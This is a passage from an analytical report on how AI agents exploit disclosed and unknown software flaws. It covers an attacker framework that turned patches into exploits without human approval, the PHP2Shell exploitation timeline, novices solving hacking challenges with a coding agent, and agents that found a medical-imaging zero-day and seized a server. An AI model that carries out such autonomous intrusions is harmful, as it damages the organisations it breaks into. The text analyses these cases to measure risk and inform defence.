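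Google's annual totals apparently leave out flaws from earlier years, which a connected agent can learn the most about. Attackers still use known flaws heavily. In the second half of 2025, they got in through third-party software in 44.5% of the intrusions covered by Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, up from 2.9% in the first half, and mostly used known CVEs. The data cover only some of Google's customers, and a few big campaigns could explain such a large jump.

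Two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers show how short the disclosure-day period can be. Attackers were already using them together as zero-days in late August 2026. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Huntress Labs and other researchers had used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, and whose operators probably also used language models to build their exploits. For flaws like these, the second column of the invented table might apply by the fourth day after disclosure rather than the fourth week.

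### An AI framework that starts from patches

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes an attacker who had automated disclosure-day attacks with a framework called exploit_agent. Google found the framework on a server that its operator had left exposed. It used several language models, some hosted by AI companies and some running locally. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval.

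Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". Two months earlier, Riley notes, it had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use. Comments in the configuration file were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

There is fairly strong evidence that the framework existed and could attack by itself, but much less evidence about how well it worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but some of that data may have been stolen by other methods, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells (small programs that let an attacker control a web server). A configuration comment called exploit_agent a "pilot", and the published details don't include its success rate.

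A connected test on old flaws would be a poor guide to exploit_agent, even though exploit_agent was online. The agent starts work when a patch appears, usually before anyone has published an exploit, so its success depends mostly on b. An offline test that supplies the patch, such as the Firefox and Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, would be a better guide. But those tests may be too hard, because exploit_agent attacks web applications, where an attacker usually doesn't need to control a program's memory.

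Google suggests that attackers might prefer working from patches to searching for unknown flaws because a patch and its advisory give a language model a limited amount of material to analyse, while a search for a new flaw may have to cover an entire program.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP flaws of October 2026, known as PHP2Shell, are an example of a case where everyone has the patch but the attack is hard to build. PHP runs on about 70% of websites, and the two flaws let an attacker with no account run code on a server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so the developers left them unfixed. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits and reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation.

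News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. The timeline comes from Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026):

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Earliest exploitation attempts in Amazon's data |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoy servers receive a request shaped like an exploit |
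| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec's firewall blocks an attempt |
| 21 October, 13:34 | The CVE entries appear |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

Some attackers therefore had at least part of the information days before the advisory. A test that gives an agent no information until the CVE entry appears would not describe these attackers. But OffSeq's decoys could only record requests, so none of these attempts could have succeeded.

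Attempts then increased quickly. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials reported that none had worked. By the morning of 26 October, decoys and other sensors run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses.

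The best evidence of a successful attack also came from decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained a working shell, which let them run commands on the server. Karimi had configured the decoys to make the attack easier, with a single process handling requests. The results show that attackers could exploit the flaws, but not that they could do so reliably on ordinary servers.

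As of the afternoon of 26 October, there were no reports of mass exploitation of the PHP2Shell flaws. The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to them, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) prints the correction above its original story. The attack was real, and the intruders' commands looked like those of an AI agent, but it is no longer evidence about PHP2Shell.

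These events show how much s depends on what counts as a public exploit. Plenty of attack code was online within days, but most of the published proofs of concept worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, and CrowdSec found no public exploit that worked reliably on a default PHP setup. A tester who counted code repositories might have set s at 100%, while counting only working code would have put it close to zero for ordinary servers, even five days after disclosure. An agent that downloaded the available code would probably have wasted time on it. Language models may have made this worse, since defenders also had to sort through AI-generated exploits that didn't work.

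Building an attack from the advisory was hard, but Calif and the security company Trail of Bits both had working exploits. Trail of Bits' chief executive, Dan Guido, called its exploit "production-grade" and said it worked on standard configurations with memory randomisation switched on. Neither company had released its code. A criminal group with a similar exploit would have had reason to keep it secret, so the lack of reported breaches doesn't prove there were none.

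Later accounts differ. On 30 October, Whittaker wrote that the industry had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) appeared on 4 November under a headline in which the exploit "ravages servers". But on 3 December, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That would be an odd question after widespread damage, so the headline is weak evidence that the situation had changed.

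### Novices with chatbots and with agents

The model also shows why AI agents might help people with little skill the most. A novice who can only run other people's code has a b of roughly zero, so the formula reduces to s·a. With the invented numbers for disclosure day, this novice succeeds against 4% of targets without an agent and 32.5% with one that can build attacks from advisories.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this change has happened. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, novices and more technical users had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges with chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots had no statistically significant effect on their results.

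The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the testers did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding.

The later study used newer models, which acted as agents instead of advising a person, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change. It supports the narrower conclusion that someone able to install Claude Code could now get past these challenges without understanding them.

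RAND's summary of the study doesn't describe the internet access that the people or the agents had, so the study can't be classified as offline or connected. Claude Code has to contact Anthropic's servers to run its model, but this doesn't mean that it could search the web during the tests. If the agents could search and solutions to the challenges were online, they might have looked up some of their answers. If only the human participants could search, the agents' advantage is more impressive than it appears.

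The agents may also have benefited from each other's work. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. At least one result therefore did not start from a clean target. They also treat this as a risk in itself, since an incompletely repaired system could be easier for the next agent to attack.

The researchers conclude that unskilled novices may be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The exploitation benchmarks make this plausible, but capture-the-flag challenges can't establish it, because each challenge has a known solution and nobody defending it.

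### Whether advisories still matter

If models become good enough at finding flaws, they may no longer need advisories. If z is the rate at which an agent succeeds with no information about the flaw, the advisory raises the success rate by b − z. This difference was very large for the GPT-4 agent of 2024, but it would be close to zero for a model that finds and exploits nearly every flaw unaided.

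A real attack now provides evidence that z is above zero. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. In November, Amazon described a case where agents seem to have found the flaw themselves. Amazon's investigators had discovered an exposed server running Cairn, an open-source framework for AI security testing, and could read its full history of prompts and output.

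The operator, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access". One server ran MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. The agents explored the application, found an upload feature, and discovered by testing that one of its fields let them write files outside the intended folder. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 11 minutes passed between mapping the application and writing files on the server. The agents eventually took full control of the server.

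This attack is close to the setting that pairs a zero-day prompt with a connected harness. The agents were online, but there was presumably no CVE entry for them to find, as there would be for an old benchmark flaw. MONAI Label is open source, so they might have read its code, although the published account describes them testing the running application. The flaw was of a familiar type, so its discovery is less surprising than a new kind of attack would be.

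Most of the campaign failed. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, describes one attempt that took 148 actions over 16 hours and included an unsuccessful attack using Log4Shell, a well-documented flaw that had been public since 2021. Against another target, the agents tried more than 30,000 password combinations without success. The agents could find an unknown flaw in 11 minutes, yet their Log4Shell attack failed, perhaps because the target had patched the flaw or never ran the affected software, in which case an advisory could not have helped.

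AISI's December 2026 test on the Zero Energy network is stronger evidence that the best models can succeed without advisories. The network had tighter security than AISI's earlier ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded even though AISI had not planted a way in. This partly answers the usual objection to zero-day tests, that testers choose targets with a known flaw. AISI says the models found attack paths that its staff had not intended.

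Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on this network is about 74% to 100%. All 12 runs used the same network, so they don't show how the model would do on others. A setup error also gave it a head start, and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards.

Advisories could not have raised a score of 100%, but they might have saved time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Saving a few hours may not matter much to an attacker with one target, but it probably would to one with thousands, which may be why exploit_agent started from patches.

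Advisories also help attackers choose targets. With a CVE entry, an attacker can look for exposed copies of the affected product instead of searching each system for flaws. More than 10,000 disclosures appear each month, far more than a person could read, though an agent could read many of them. Many of the new flaws are also valuable to attackers. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws discovered with AI let an attacker run code remotely.

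No one has yet directly compared these newest models with and without advisories on the same flaws. Both b and z have clearly risen since 2024, but the size of the remaining gap is unknown. It probably differs by task, since an advisory may add little when a flaw is easy to find in a small web application and much more when it is in an obscure part of a large program.

### What the scores leave out

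Test scores describe what happens after an agent has reached a vulnerable system. Almost all of these tests include the target's address in the prompt. A real attacker has to find suitable targets first, and even the highly automated Cairn campaign relied on an operator's list of servers.

A benchmark that supplies the target's address doesn't measure the effort of finding targets, which can be considerable. The security company CYFIRMA described a suspected North Korean campaign that looked for servers affected by the PHP flaws. The attackers used 21 hacked machines to scan a selected list of 216 hosts that were unpatched or only partly protected, including government and financial systems. They scanned slowly and abandoned a machine at the first sign of blocking.

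Most tests also have no defenders. Zero Energy had security controls but no team watching the network, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include people who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. They would probably lower the scores of today's agents, which can be easy to detect. Someone monitoring a server should notice 30,000 password attempts, for example. Google observes that attackers' AI frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", but expects them to become stealthier.

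Defenders can sometimes act before a patch exists. CrowdSec had a firewall rule against the PHP attack 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix, and its customers blocked 17 addresses before the CVE entries appeared. CrowdSec sells this protection, so its figures present it favourably, but they show that attackers cannot always reach a vulnerable program.

Patching can reduce total damage more than the success rates suggest. Suppose 1,000 servers have a flaw on disclosure day and attackers try them all. With the invented success rate of 32.5%, they break into 325. If they wait four weeks instead, the owners of 600 servers have installed the patch by then. Public exploits have raised the success rate against the remaining 400 to 60%, but the attackers break into only 240.

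If the owners had patched only 300 servers, the total would have been 420, higher than on disclosure day. The comparison therefore depends on whether patches spread faster than exploits. The servers left unpatched may be the least well monitored, which would make them easier targets than the original 1,000.

Some owners can't patch quickly. The PHP flaws affected versions as old as 5.4, but OffSeq lists fixes only for versions 7.4 and later, so anyone running an older version had to upgrade first. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers run outdated versions. CISA gave US federal agencies three days, until 26 November, to deal with the MONAI Label flaw after adding it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. But The Hacker News reported in *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) that no patched release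 existed, which would leave owners to restrict access or stop using the software.
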